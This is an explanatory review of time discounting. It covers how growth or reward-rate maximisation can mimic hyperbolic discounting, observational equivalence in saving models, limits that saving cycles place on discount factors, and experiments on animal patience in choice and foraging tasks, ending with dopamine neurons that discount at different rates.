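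### The horizon as the hyperbolic parameter

Psychologists usually treat k as a personal trait and estimate it from choices. In the growth model without interest, k must equal 1/H, where H is the time until the earlier payment. Moving that payment from one year away to ten should therefore reduce the estimated k from 1 to 0.1 per year. Adamou and colleagues trace this constraint to work by Joel Myerson and Leonard Green.

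A decline in k would not be enough to confirm the theory. For a person with genuinely hyperbolic tastes, the ratio at indifference is

(1 + kH)/(1 + k(H + D)) = 1/(1 + D/(H + 1/k))

so an observer who fits a hyperbola to the delay between the payments will estimate a parameter of 1/(H + 1/k). If k is 0.2, this estimate falls from 0.167 to 0.067 as H rises from one year to ten. Both theories predict a straight line if the observer plots the reciprocal of the estimate against H. For a growth maximiser the line passes through the origin, and for hyperbolic tastes it crosses the vertical axis at 1/k, which is five years in this case.

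Another experiment could guarantee both payments, which should remove a hyperbola caused by doubt about the payer but leave the growth maximiser's unchanged. A further experiment could tell people that their next choice will come on a fixed date, whatever they pick now, which should remove the hyperbolic part of the discounting. Adamou and colleagues planned experiments with money payments, which can test the model directly because its predictions concern money rather than the enjoyment of consumption.

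The model also predicts preference reversals. Without interest, Fiona initially prefers 2,500 dollars in two years, which is 1,250 a year, to 1,000 dollars in one year. She switches to the earlier payment once it is less than D × A/(B − A) away, where A and B are the smaller and larger payments and D is the time between them. In this example, that is eight months. Adamou and colleagues attribute the switch to a change in her circumstances, since she prefers faster growth throughout.

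Switching would probably not make her wealth grow faster. Suppose the same offer comes round again each time she is paid. Always waiting for the 2,500 brings in 1,250 a year. With eleven months of the first year gone, she could take the 1,000 next month and start again. At her usual rate, she would earn another 1,250 over the following year, giving her 2,250 by the time she could have had 2,500. She should therefore wait. The formula ranks switching higher because it treats the remaining wait as the whole interval between payments, which gives 12,000 a year for the 1,000 and about 2,300 a year for the 2,500. That would be right only if offers with a one-month wait kept arriving.

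The problem is worst when the earlier payment is immediate. H is then zero and the growth rate is infinite, so the model predicts that nobody will ever wait, yet 18% of the people in Keren and Roelofsma's experiment did. Adamou and colleagues acknowledge that the model becomes unrealistic as H approaches zero, because it assumes the person could repeat the choice impossibly often.

Adding a fixed pause τ between choices, as models of foraging animals do, would keep the growth rate finite. The estimated parameter would then be 1/(H + τ), and hyperbolic tastes with k = 1/τ would give the same value. An observer would have to vary the pause to tell the two explanations apart.

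### One saving rate and many discount functions

Growth maximisation leads people with the same aim to discount differently. Models of saving pose a harder problem for an observer, because people who discount differently can behave identically in them.

In one model economy, a planner decides how much to save. Capital K produces output K^α and wears out completely in one period, so the planner divides output between consumption and next period's capital. The utility of consumption is its logarithm, and the planner discounts quasi-hyperbolically, giving utility in successive periods the weights 1, βδ, βδ² and so on. The planner can't bind later planners, who will apply the same weights starting from their own periods.

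Suppose that later planners save some constant share of output. If today's planner leaves 1% more capital, consumption will be about α% higher next period, α²% higher in the period after, and so on. Adding up these gains with the weights 1, δ, δ² from next period onwards gives

α + δα² + δ²α³ + … = α/(1 − αδ)

Today's planner gives this sum a weight of βδ. Writing Y for output and K′ for next period's capital, the planner therefore maximises

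ln(Y − K′) + (αβδ/(1 − αδ)) × ln K′

and the best saving rate is

K′/Y = αβδ/(1 − αδ + αβδ)

With logarithmic utility, the share that later planners save only adds a constant to the total utility of today's planner, so today's planner saves the same share whatever they expect later planners to do. Every planner is in the same position, so they all save this share. A planner who wrongly expected to be more patient in future would save the same share too, so you can't tell from the saving rate whether a planner foresees their later changes of mind.

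With α = 0.3, an exponential discounter with δ = 0.8 and a quasi-hyperbolic discounter with β = 0.8 and δ = 0.943 both save 24% of output. Their economies therefore follow the same path from any given starting amount of capital, even though they weight a gain ten periods away at 0.107 and 0.447 respectively.

### Households in a market

The matching pairs of β and δ depend on who does the saving. Krusell, Kuruşçu and Smith (2002), in *Equilibrium Welfare and Government Policy with Quasi-geometric Discounting*, compare the planner with many small households that take wages and interest rates as given. For such a household, 1% more wealth means 1% more consumption in every later period, which is worth 1/(1 − δ) from next period onwards. The household therefore saves a share βδ/(1 − δ + βδ) of its lifetime wealth. The whole economy saves α times this share of output.

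| β | δ that gives 24% saving under a planner | δ that gives 24% saving with households |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 0.9 | 0.866 | 0.816 |
| 0.8 | 0.943 | 0.833 |
| 0.75 | 0.988 | 0.842 |
| 0.5 | None below 1 | 0.889 |

The observed saving rate is compatible with every value in the last column. Krusell and colleagues conclude that no one can estimate β and δ separately in this economy, even with data on individual households. But an observer who knows that a planner is in charge can rule out any β below about 0.74.

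If households had the planner's parameters, 0.8 and 0.943, they would save 28% of output instead of the planner's 24%. Today's decision-maker expects later ones to save too little, so part of the benefit of leaving them more is that they will save some of it. A household treats the market return as fixed, while a planner knows that more capital lowers the return and therefore expects a smaller increase in later saving. Krusell and colleagues prove that the market outcome is better for the current consumer than the planner's whenever β differs from 1.

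### Only the area under the discount function matters

The equivalence extends well beyond quasi-hyperbolic weights. In *Ramsey Meets Laibson in the Neoclassical Growth Model*, Barro (1999) studied households in continuous time whose discount rate falls with delay in any smooth way. If utility is logarithmic and they can't commit to a plan, they consume a constant fraction of their wealth each year.

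A small proportional increase in wealth raises consumption by the same proportion at every later date. The total value of this increase is that proportion multiplied by the area under the discount function, so one more dollar of wealth is worth the area divided by wealth. One more dollar of consumption now is worth 1/c, where c is current consumption. These values are equal at the optimum, so c is wealth divided by the area.

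For an exponential discounter with a rate of 5% a year, the area under the discount function is 1/0.05 = 20, and consumption is 5% of wealth a year. Anyone else whose discount function has an area of 20 also consumes 5% a year. The table shows three such functions. The middle one is a steeper version of the simple hyperbola, which has an infinite area.

| Delay in years | e^(−0.05t) | 1/(1 + 0.05t)² | 0.6 × e^(−0.03t) after the first instant |
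|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.951 | 0.907 | 0.582 |
| 10 | 0.607 | 0.444 | 0.444 |
| 50 | 0.082 | 0.082 | 0.134 |
| 100 | 0.007 | 0.028 | 0.030 |

The 5% is an average of the discount rates at all delays, and it can be far from the rate at any particular delay. In one of Barro's examples, the discount rate starts at 52% a year and falls towards 2%, but households save as if it were always 5.2%. An economist who fitted the standard constant-rate model to their saving would therefore find no sign that the rate falls.

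The discount function may also fail to determine the saving rule. *Consumption-Savings Decisions with Quasi-Geometric Discounting* (Krusell and Smith, 1999) showed that quasi-hyperbolic consumers with an infinite horizon can follow any of many rules, because their best choice today depends on what they expect their later selves to do. The formulas above give the rule they would follow if the horizon were finite but very long.

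### What would separate the explanations

In the life-history models, changes in the cost of later reproduction identified the discount factor. The equivalent here would be changes in the return on saving, but with logarithmic utility these provide no information about discounting. A higher return makes saving more rewarding, but it also makes savers richer, so they can afford to consume more now. These effects cancel exactly, so the saving rate stays at 24% for every discount function that fits.

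If utility has a different curvature, the effects no longer cancel, and saving depends on expected returns. People with different discount functions then respond differently to returns in the near and distant future, so a period of changing interest rates can help distinguish these discount functions. A constant interest rate would not help, because the two preference models in *Equivalent Representations of Non-Exponential Discounting Models* then fit the same behaviour, as long as consumption stays proportional to lifetime wealth. Observing only the level at which capital settles would not help either, because Krusell and colleagues find that in the market economy this level depends on the same combination of β and δ for a family of utility functions with different curvatures.

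Habits can break the equivalence even with logarithmic utility. In *Does observational equivalence always hold in hyperbolic discounting models?*, people's past consumption affects how much they enjoy consumption now, and no exponential discounter would follow the hyperbolic discounter's saving rule.

Barro prefers evidence from changes in people's ability to commit, for example through pension accounts with penalties for early withdrawal. An exponential discounter will carry out today's plan anyway, so being able to commit does not change their behaviour. The next table shows what would happen in the discrete-time economy if full commitment suddenly became possible.

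| Who saves | Saving rate before | First period with commitment | Later periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, δ = 0.8 | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| Households, β = 0.8, δ = 0.833 | 24% | 21% | 25% |
| Planner, β = 0.8, δ = 0.943 | 24% | 24% | 28% |

The quasi-hyperbolic households save less at first and more later, because they consume more now and make their future selves do the saving. Barro finds the same pattern in simulations. With the strongest short-run impatience he simulates, consumption jumps by 76% when commitment becomes possible, drops below its old path after about two years, and rises above it permanently after 41 years. Capital eventually reaches almost twice its former level. With milder impatience, where the discount rate starts only ten percentage points above its long-run value, consumption initially jumps by 14% and capital ends up 10% higher.

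This pattern over time would be better evidence than a comparison between countries. Countries with strict rules on pension withdrawals may have adopted them because their citizens already wanted to save, which would produce a correlation between strict rules and saving even if everyone discounted exponentially. But an existing desire to save would not easily explain why citizens saved less in the first years after the rules came in.

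A planner's willingness to give up consumption for commitment also helps distinguish the two kinds of discounting. The quasi-hyperbolic planner in the table would give up as much as 8.7% of this period's consumption to bind later planners, while the exponential one would give up nothing. On policy, Krusell and colleagues find that a government able to fix future taxes in advance would subsidise future saving for quasi-hyperbolic consumers. Exponential consumers with the same saving rate would not benefit from the subsidy.

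### Saving rules when the technology is unknown

These calculations assume that the observer knows how capital produces output. If discounting is exponential, the observer can then easily find δ without knowing the utility function. Once capital has settled at a constant level, one more unit of it must produce 1/δ units next period, or the saver would want to change the amount. In the example, capital settles where one more unit produces 0.3/0.24 = 1.25 units, so δ is 0.8.

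If we don't know the technology, we can infer much less from the saving rule. Boldrin and Montrucchio (1986), in *On the indeterminacy of capital accumulation paths*, proved that any twice differentiable saving rule is optimal in some growth model if the discount factor is small enough. Their proof constructs the model from the rule.

A simple version of such a construction shows why impatience is necessary. Let x be the stock of capital now, y the stock next period and h(x) the rule, with stocks between 0 and 1. An optimal saver chooses y to maximise V(x, y) + δU(y), where V is this period's payoff and U is the value of entering the next period with y. Instead of starting with V, choose the total first:

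yh(x) − y²/2 − Lx²/2 + mx

For any x, this total is largest when y = h(x), where it equals U(x) = h(x)²/2 − Lx²/2 + mx. Subtracting δU(y) from the total gives a payoff V for which the rule h is optimal.

To make economic sense, V should increase with the current stock, decrease with the amount set aside for next period, and have diminishing returns. A large enough m ensures the first two properties. Diminishing returns require a large L, particularly if the rule is steep, but subtracting δU(y) also adds δLy²/2, which has increasing returns. V therefore has diminishing returns only if δ is small enough to limit this term.

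The rule h(x) = 4x(1 − x) is a standard example of chaos, in which tiny differences in the starting stock grow until the paths are unrelated. With L = 30, m = 130 and δ = 0.01, V has all the required properties. A perfectly rational saver could therefore produce chaotic swings in capital, but this saver values a gain next period at a hundredth of the same gain now.

If an observer knows only the saving rule, the identified set always includes every sufficiently small discount factor. The observer can therefore infer from the rule that someone is impatient, but never that they are patient.

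### What cycles rule out

Some saving rules do put an upper limit on the discount factor. *Period Three Implies Heavy Discounting* (1994) considers savers with a single stock and strictly diminishing returns, and proves that an optimal path can't repeat every three periods unless the discount rate exceeds 82% per period. The rate is 1/δ − 1, where δ is the discount factor, so δ must be below 0.55. Nishimura and Yano found the exact limit, about 0.382, in *On the least upper bound of discount factors* (1996), and Tapan Mitra found it independently.

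Nishimura and Yano worked with prices for the stock, and a short argument of that kind gives the limit. The price of a stock is the value to the saver of one more unit, so diminishing returns mean that larger stocks have lower prices. The gap between any two stocks is the difference in their sizes multiplied by the difference in their prices.

One more unit of the current stock raises the payoff V by that stock's price, and setting aside one more unit for next period lowers V by δ times next period's price. Because returns strictly diminish, the gap between two stocks on an optimal path must be greater than δ times the gap between the stocks that follow them.

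Now suppose the stock goes from low to middle to high and back to low. Write g for the gap between low and middle, and G for the gap between middle and high. Low and middle lead to middle and high, so g > δG. Middle and high lead to high and low, so G is greater than δ times the gap between low and high. Both the size difference and the price difference between low and high are sums of the two smaller differences, and the product of these sums is at least (√g + √G)². Therefore

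G > δ(√g + √G)² > δG(√δ + 1)²

Dividing by G and taking square roots gives √δ + δ < 1, so δ is below 0.382. A cycle in the opposite direction has the same limit.

A two-period cycle puts no such limit on the discount factor δ. The two stocks change places, so the condition is only that a gap must be greater than δ times itself, which is true for any δ below 1. For every discount factor below 1, the rule y = 1 − x, which alternates between two stocks, is optimal for some saver. Of the four types of four-period cycle, one is compatible with any discount factor, and the other three have limits lower than 0.382.

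The whole saving rule can limit δ more tightly than one of its cycles does. The chaotic rule 4x(1 − x) has a three-period cycle through about 0.188, 0.611 and 0.950, so δ must be below 0.382. The rule also has a steady state at 0.75, and small departures from it double each period. If prices change smoothly with the stock, doubling a departure quadruples the gap, so δ can be at most 0.25.

Knowing the technology narrows the possibilities further. Deng, Khan and Mitra (2020), in *Exact parametric restrictions for 3-cycles in the RSS model*, give the exact conditions for three-period cycles in a particular two-sector economy. These conditions depend on labour productivity and the rate at which capital wears out, as well as on the discount factor.

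The degree of impatience implied by a limit of 0.382 depends on the length of a period. If a period is a year, the saver values next year's gain at less than 38.2% of the same gain now, which is more impatient than almost any estimate for people's saving. If it is 20 years, the limit corresponds to a discount factor of 0.953 a year, which is quite ordinary. The observer also has to know that the saver's own choices cause the cycle, because a three-year weather pattern could make even a very patient farmer's stocks rise and fall.

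## Animal experiments on waiting for food

In an animal laboratory, the experimenter decides how much food each option provides, how soon it arrives and how long the animal then waits before it can choose again. The experimenter can change one of these at a time, which helps to separate explanations that fit the same choices. Economists who study saving, by contrast, usually have to guess what returns and risks the saver expected.

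### Fitting a hyperbola

In the standard task, an animal chooses repeatedly between a small reward soon and a larger one later. Kane, Bornstein and colleagues, in *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks*, gave rats two levers. One delivered 40 microlitres of sugar water after one second, and the other delivered 40, 80 or 120 microlitres after one to six seconds. Each episode began with ten trials that each offered only one lever, so that the rats could learn what both did. The rats then chose freely between the levers for ten trials.

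As with people, the experimenter finds the immediate reward that the animal treats as equal to a delayed one. If four drops of juice in five seconds match two drops now, and four drops in ten seconds match 1.33 drops now, the weights fit a hyperbola with k = 0.2 per second. Real choices are noisy, so the experimenter chooses the k that makes the whole set of choices most likely.

Discounting can also be measured from errors instead of choices. In *Single caudate neurons encode temporally discounted value for formulating motivation for action*, a cue showed monkeys the size of the reward and a delay of 0, 3.3 or 6.9 seconds, and they then had to release a bar when a red spot turned green. They made more mistakes when the reward was small or the delay was long, and the researchers fitted a hyperbola to the error rates.

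Fitted discount functions for animals are extremely steep. According to *Biases in preferences for sequences of outcomes in monkeys*, a reward typically loses half its value in one to five seconds, so k is between 0.2 and 1 per second. If discounting were exponential and food lost half its value every five seconds, food a minute away would be worth 1/4,096 of the same food now. The mortality and growth rates in the life-history models are far too low to explain such steep discounting. Blanchard and Hayden (2015), in *Monkeys Are More Patient in a Foraging Task*, took the mismatch as a reason to doubt that the standard task measures time preference at all.

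The shape of the function is less certain than its steepness. *Ventral striatum supports Methylphenidate therapeutic effects on impulsive choices* fitted both shapes to the choices of three monkeys. The exponential function fitted better in 85% of cases, though usually by a small margin. Under this fit, rewards lost half their value in about three to six seconds.

### Reward rate inside and outside a pursuit

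Behavioural ecologists have long assumed that foraging animals maximise their reward rate, which is total reward divided by total time, including the time between opportunities. In *The value of initiating a pursuit in temporal decision-making*, Sutlief, Walters and colleagues work out how such an animal would appear to discount. They use "pursuit" for any activity that takes time and may bring a reward.

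Suppose a pursuit takes time t and yields r. For each time the animal takes it, the animal also spends an average time T on everything else and collects R there. Its overall reward rate is then

(r + R)/(t + T)

The value of the pursuit is the immediate reward s that would give the same rate. An immediate reward takes no time, so s satisfies

(s + R)/T = (r + R)/(t + T)

which gives

s = (r − (R/T) × t)/(1 + t/T)

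If the animal gets nothing outside the pursuit, R is zero and this becomes r/(1 + t/T), which is the psychologists' hyperbola with 1/T in place of k. In the growth models, a freelancer discounted by a similar hyperbola, with the time until the earlier payment in place of T.

Suppose a pigeon must wait ten seconds after each meal before it can choose again. It can have two pellets immediately or four after ten seconds. Choosing the two pellets every time brings in 2/10 = 0.2 pellets a second, and choosing the four brings in 4/20 = 0.2. The pigeon is indifferent, so an experimenter would assign a weight of 0.5 to four pellets delayed by ten seconds. At 20 seconds the weight would be 0.333, and at 30 seconds 0.25. These weights lie exactly on a hyperbola with k = 0.1.

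Yet this pigeon has no preference for earlier food. If the experimenter added ten seconds of waiting after the two pellets, both options would take 20 seconds, and the pigeon would always choose the four. It would then wait ten seconds even for 2.1 pellets rather than take two at once. It appeared to discount because choosing the delayed reward also postponed every meal after it.

### Two costs of time

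If the pigeon also finds one pellet during the ten-second pause, four pellets after a ten-second wait are worth (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 immediate pellets, so waiting reduces their value by 2.5 pellets.

Sutlief and colleagues divide this into two parts. The opportunity cost is the one pellet the pigeon could have earned by spending those ten seconds outside the pursuit. They call the other 1.5 pellets the apportionment cost. After subtracting the opportunity cost, the pigeon gains three pellets from the pursuit, but it can collect them only once every 20 seconds. An immediate reward would be available every ten seconds, so 1.5 pellets would raise the overall rate by the same amount.

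The apportionment cost produces the hyperbola, and it remains when there is no food outside the pursuit. The opportunity cost grows in proportion to the delay and can make the value of a reward negative. The table shows the weights an experimenter would infer when the pause lasts ten seconds. The last column is for a loss of four pellets, where a weight of 0.5 means the delayed loss is half as bad as an immediate one.

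| Delay in seconds | Four pellets, no food outside | Four pellets, one pellet outside | Two pellets, one pellet outside | Loss of four pellets, one pellet outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.667 | 0.583 | 0.500 | 0.750 |
| 10 | 0.500 | 0.375 | 0.250 | 0.625 |
| 20 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 40 | 0.200 | 0 | −0.200 | 0.400 |

When food is available outside, the larger reward appears to lose value more slowly than the smaller one. Psychologists call this the magnitude effect and usually count it as an anomaly. It arises here because the animal forgoes two pellets of outside food during a 20-second wait, whatever the size of the reward. Two pellets is all of a two-pellet reward but only half of a four-pellet one. Losses also appear to lose weight more slowly than gains, which is called the sign effect, because the animal still suffers the loss after the delay and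 also forgoes outside food while it waits.

These explanations are easy to test by removing the outside food. R is then zero, and the formula gives the same weight to rewards of every size and to losses, so both effects should disappear. If the effects come from the animal's tastes instead, they should persist.

### Preference reversal without a change of mind

The delay effect is a switch from the smaller reward to the larger one when the experimenter adds the same delay to both. *Preference Reversal* (1981) reports a clear case in pigeons. All six birds preferred a small reward that came almost immediately to a larger one that came after four seconds. The researchers then added a delay to both rewards, varying it between 0.01 and 12 seconds over 320 sessions and 11 months. Every bird came to prefer the larger reward as the added delay grew.

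Sutlief and colleagues show that a rate maximiser would also switch. Suppose each trial includes a ten-second pause with no food, and the pigeon can have two pellets at once or four after 15 seconds. The rates are 0.2 and 0.16 pellets a second, so it takes the two pellets. If the experimenter adds ten seconds to both delays, the rates become 0.1 and 0.114, and it takes the four pellets. The added delay lowers the reward rate, so the pigeon forgoes less food by waiting another 15 seconds.

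A pigeon that really discounted hyperbolically, with k = 0.1, would make the same two choices. The two pigeons would differ if they could choose again after the first ten seconds. The hyperbolic pigeon would then face two pellets now or four in 15 seconds. It would switch to the two, because the delayed four are worth only 1.6 immediate pellets to it. The rate maximiser would keep waiting for the four, because a policy of taking the two still yields 0.1 pellets a second over the whole cycle. So a switch in choice between conditions that each last for weeks, like the one in the 1981 experiment, can't separate the two accounts if the added delay also lengthens the trials.

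*When is it adaptive to be patient?* predicts that preferences reverse whenever waiting makes an animal miss opportunities elsewhere, and that the direction of the reversal depends on whether the animal will face the same choice again. It also questions whether wild animals often face choices like those in the standard task.

### Delays after the food

A rate maximiser takes into account all the time in a trial, whereas an animal that discounts only the next reward ignores whatever happens after eating. Experimenters can therefore tell the two apart by moving time from before the food to after it, or by adding time after it.

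Tommy Blanchard, John Pearson and Benjamin Hayden did this with monkeys in 2013. As *Rational inattention and tonic dopamine* describes, trials in their standard version always lasted six seconds, so a longer wait before the reward meant a shorter one after it. The delay after the reward averaged three seconds. The best strategy was always to take the larger reward, because the reward rate depended only on reward size. In another version, the delay after the reward was the same for both options and lasted between 0 and 10 seconds.

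The results fitted neither account completely. *Rationalizing Decision-Making* reports that the monkeys' apparent discounting depended clearly on the length of the delay after the reward, which a preference for earlier food wouldn't explain. But the delay that best explained their choices was always shorter than the actual delay. They behaved as if they were maximising their reward rate while counting only part of the time after eating.

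As a simplified example of the impatience this mistake can produce, suppose each trial lasts 6 seconds and a monkey counts only half of the time after the reward. A trial with an immediate reward then seems to last 3 seconds, and one with a reward after 4 seconds seems to last 4 + 1 = 5 seconds. The monkey therefore gives the later reward 3/5 the weight of the immediate one, as a hyperbolic discounter with k = 1/6 would.

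If trials lasted 12 seconds, the same monkey would give a reward after four seconds a weight of 6/8, or 0.75, which implies a k of 1/12. A hyperbolic discounter who considered only the next reward would still give it a weight of 0.6. Another test is to signal the delay after the reward. Kane and colleagues note that discounting fell in earlier studies when researchers gave a clear cue for this delay or a small reward at the end of it. This is good evidence that inattention to the later delay caused some of the apparent impatience, because the cue didn't change the wait for the main reward.

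Kane and colleagues cite Melissa Bateson and Alex Kacelnik's 1996 work on starlings among the studies that found animals insensitive to delays after food, as if they maximised their rate of food intake but counted only the time before eating. The review *Time discounting and time preference in animals* concludes that animals may discount little or not at all, and still choose the smaller reward because they don't fully count the delay after it.

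It is less clear why the monkeys would make this mistake. *Rationalizing Decision-Making* points out that animals time intervals from milliseconds to minutes quite accurately in other tasks, so a bad internal clock is unlikely to be the full explanation. *Rational inattention and tonic dopamine* suggests that animals attend closely to time while their actions can still affect the outcome and less closely afterwards. Both hypotheses predict that the monkeys will underestimate the delay after the reward. Giving them an additional reward for timing that delay accurately would help to separate the hypotheses, because it should improve their attention but not a bad clock.

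### The same rule in a patch and in a choice

In 2001, David Stephens and Dack Anderson proposed that one simple rule could make an animal look shortsighted in the standard task and nearly optimal in the wild. They tested captive blue jays in two situations. In the standard task, the bird chose between a small reward and a larger one. In the other, which resembled foraging in a patch of food, it received the small reward and then decided whether to stay for more or leave.

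Suppose a jay can choose two pellets after five seconds or four pellets after 20 seconds, with a 30-second pause before the next choice. Always taking the two pellets gives 2/35 = 0.057 pellets a second, and always taking the four gives 4/50 = 0.08. A jay that considers only the time until the food arrives compares 2/5 with 4/20, chooses the two pellets, and so gets less food in the long run.

In the patch version, the jay has already eaten two pellets. It can wait 15 seconds for two more, or leave and spend 30 + 5 = 35 seconds getting two from the next patch. Using the same rule, the jay compares 2/15 with 2/35 pellets per second and correctly stays. The rule works in the patch version because the 30-second pause comes before the next food, so the jay counts it.

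This isn't a coincidence of these numbers. Write A₁ and A₂ for the small and large amounts, t₁ and t₂ for the times they take, and T for the pause. Staying gives a higher long-term rate if A₂/(T + t₂) is greater than A₁/(T + t₁). Multiplying out and rearranging gives

(A₂ − A₁)/(t₂ − t₁) > A₁/(T + t₁)

which is exactly the comparison that the short-term rule makes in the patch.

*Choice and context* later tested whether captive blue jays used the same short-term rule in both situations, and the results went against it. The algebra still explains why an animal can perform well in a patch without considering the long term.

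Blanchard and Hayden alternated a patch-leaving task with a standard choice task in four rhesus monkeys, and the monkeys too were significantly more patient in the patch. Formulas for the best reward rate, with no adjustable parameters, fitted their patch decisions well, while the value of k from the choice task fitted them poorly. Day-to-day changes in patience were uncorrelated between the two tasks, though they should have been correlated if k were a stable trait.

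Evan Carter and David Redish found a similar gap in 2016 when they gave rats foraging and choice tasks designed to be equivalent. According to Kane and colleagues' summary of these studies, the rats came closer to the best long-term rate of reward in foraging, and discount functions fitted to their choices failed to predict their foraging. Someone with only the choice data would have concluded that the rats were much less patient than their foraging implied.

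### Why accepting is easier than choosing

Sutlief and colleagues offer a different reason for the gap. To decide whether to accept a single option, an animal needs to compare only the option's own rate, r/t, with the rate outside it, R/T. The overall rate is an average of these two, weighted by the time spent in each, so adding the option raises the overall rate whenever r/t is above R/T, however the animal divides its time.

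The choice between two options also depends on the weights. The smaller, sooner reward often has the higher rate during its pursuit, but pursuing it takes up less of the whole cycle. An animal that underestimates how much time it spends outside the pursuit will give that high rate too much weight.

The next table uses rewards and times from one of Sutlief and colleagues' simulations. The small reward is 2 units after 2.5 seconds, the larger one is 4.75 units after 8 seconds, and the outside time is 10 seconds. We also assume that the animal collects 3 units of food during the outside time. The second row shows an animal that counts only 30% of both the outside time and the outside food. The third shows an animal that counts only 30% of the outside time but all of the outside food.

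| What the animal believes about the outside | Rate with small reward | Rate with larger reward | Choice between the two | Response to either one alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 units in 10 seconds (correct) | 0.400 | 0.431 | Larger | Accepts |
| 0.9 units in 3 seconds | 0.527 | 0.514 | Smaller | Accepts |
| 3 units in 3 seconds | 0.909 | 0.705 | Smaller | Refuses |

The animal in the second row still believes that the outside rate is 0.3 units a second, so it correctly accepts either reward when offered only one, and its mistake shows only when it has to choose between the two. The animal in the third row believes that the outside rate is 1 unit a second, which is higher than the rate inside either pursuit, so it makes mistakes in both kinds of decision.

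Sutlief and colleagues compared ways of misjudging time and reward inside and outside a pursuit. Only one produced both impatient choices and the best decisions about single options: giving too little weight to time and reward outside the pursuit relative to those inside it, while judging both reward rates correctly. They call this the malapportionment hypothesis. It covers more situations than a failure to count the delay after food, because time outside the pursuit also includes travelling, waiting for an opportunity or pursuing something else.

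Their hypothesis still leaves two explanations that no pattern of accepting, refusing and choosing can distinguish. An animal that counts only 30% of the time and reward outside the pursuit makes exactly the same decisions as one that counts the time and reward inside it 3.33 times over, because both give the inside the same weight relative to the outside. To tell the two apart, the experimenter would need a separate measure of how long the animal believes each part of the cycle lasts.

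Animals also don't always show the good performance that the hypothesis explains. In *Subjective costs drive overly patient foraging strategies in rats* (2013), rats had to decide whether to wait for food or go elsewhere. They could have earned more food by accepting only short delays, but they often waited surprisingly long. Neither foraging theory nor discounting predicted this, and the researchers explained it by a subjective cost of refusing an option. An observer who assumed there was no such cost could mistake reluctance to leave for patience.

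### Rats that stay too long

The strongest evidence against misjudged time as the sole explanation comes from Kane and colleagues. They tested eight rats in a foraging task where each lever press delivered less sugar water than the last, and a rat could leave for a fresh patch but had to spend time travelling there. The best policy is to leave when the next press would yield sugar water at a lower rate than the average for the environment.

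The rats correctly stayed longer when travel took 30 seconds instead of 10, and left sooner when the patch ran down faster. But they stayed too long in almost every condition, by an average of 3.4 presses in the travel experiment. Staying too long lowered their average reward rate, so they must have misjudged the rates or cared about something else.

Doubling all the rewards and all the times leaves the reward rate unchanged, so it shouldn't affect a rate maximiser, but the rats stayed about 1.9 presses longer. Another experiment kept each press at 15 seconds but moved three of those seconds from after the food to before it. The rats then left about 2.3 presses earlier. An aversion to leaving could explain why they stayed too long in general, but not why the position of those three seconds mattered.

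Insensitivity to the delay after food could explain the overstaying, so Kane and colleagues tested another eight rats with delays of 3 and 12 seconds after the food. These rats left about 1.4 presses earlier with the longer delay, as they should have. If they had underestimated the delay, they would have overstayed by more in the 12-second condition, but they didn't.

The same rats then did the standard choice task. In one version, a longer wait for food lengthened the trial, and in the other it didn't. A rate maximiser would ignore the wait in the second version. There, the wait still reduced the rats' choices of the larger reward, but the effect was about a third weaker than in the first version. The rats behaved as if they disliked waiting for food and also cared about how much the wait lengthened the trial.

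The model that best fitted all the experiments discounts every future reward, including those in later trials. Kane and colleagues call its discount function quasi-hyperbolic, but it is an average of a fast and a slow exponential rather than weights of 1, βδ and βδ². For three of the eight rats, the function fitted to foraging predicted their choices better than the one fitted to the choices themselves. Blanchard and Hayden found a much weaker connection between the tasks in monkeys, although their comparison used a simple hyperbola and considered only the next reward.

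One of the paper's reviewers objected that Kane and colleagues could not reject the whole idea that rats misjudge time, because they had tested only a few versions of it. The criticism is fair because the delay in the foraging task was always the same, so the rats could have learned it, whereas the delay after food in many choice experiments changes from trial to trial.

The table below compares the main explanations. The middle column covers the case where the experimenter lengthens the pause after both rewards by the same amount. The last column covers the case where the experimenter makes trials equally long whichever reward the animal chooses.

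| Explanation | Longer pause after both rewards | Equal trial lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic taste, next reward only | No change | Impatient |
| Highest rate up to the moment of eating | No change | Impatient |
| Highest overall rate, all time counted | More patient | Takes the larger reward |
| Highest overall rate, time after food underweighted | More patient | Impatient |
| Discounting of all future rewards | More patient | Impatient |

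The monkeys and rats mostly fit the last two rows. A clear signal for the delay after food can distinguish these rows, because it should make an animal more patient if it underweights that delay, but should not affect an animal that discounts and already knows the delay. Monkeys became more patient when given such signals, which supports underweighting. Discounting better explains the behaviour of Kane and colleagues' rats, so both may play a part, perhaps to different degrees in different tasks.

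Even rate maximisation can't be distinguished from discounting when the discounting is slow. Kane and colleagues' model converges to the best long-term rate as its discount factor approaches 1, so an observer can exclude steep discounting but not a very small amount of it. An evolved response to uncertain hazards could produce the same steep weights as discounting would.

### Dopamine neurons with different discount rates

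Neural recordings provide evidence that doesn't depend entirely on choices. Many neuroscientists think that dopamine neurons signal prediction errors, the difference between what an animal expected and what it now expects or receives. In temporal-difference learning, the standard computer model of this process, the error at each step is

reward + δ × (predicted value of the next state) − (predicted value of the current state)

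If a cue signals food after t steps, the predicted value rises by δᵗ times the value of the food. Comparing a neuron's responses to cues for near and distant food should therefore identify its own δ, if its responses are proportional to the prediction error.

Masset and colleagues applied this idea in a 2025 study in *Nature*. They recorded from dopamine neurons in mice during two tasks and found that individual neurons discounted at different rates, according to Harvard's Department of Molecular and Cellular Biology (MCB). Some mainly tracked immediate rewards, while others tracked rewards over much longer periods. Researchers had previously regarded this variation as noise. The team also used artificial neural networks to explore the advantages of learning on several timescales at once.

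A mixture like this can produce a hyperbola-like curve from exponential parts. Suppose half the neurons have a discount factor of 0.5 per second and half have 0.9, and the animal's choices follow the average of their discount curves. The weight on a reward falls by 30% in the first second but by only about 10% in the eleventh, because by then the neurons with the lower factor contribute almost nothing. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, had already shown in a computer model that many exponential discounters with different factors can together behave hyperbolically. The mathematics is the same as for an animal averaging over unknown hazards, except that the average here is over neurons.

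*Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* found that the time horizon of dopamine signals in rats also varied with anatomy, shortening from the ventral to the dorsomedial and then the dorsolateral striatum. Signals with shorter horizons discounted future rewards faster and averaged past rewards over a shorter period.

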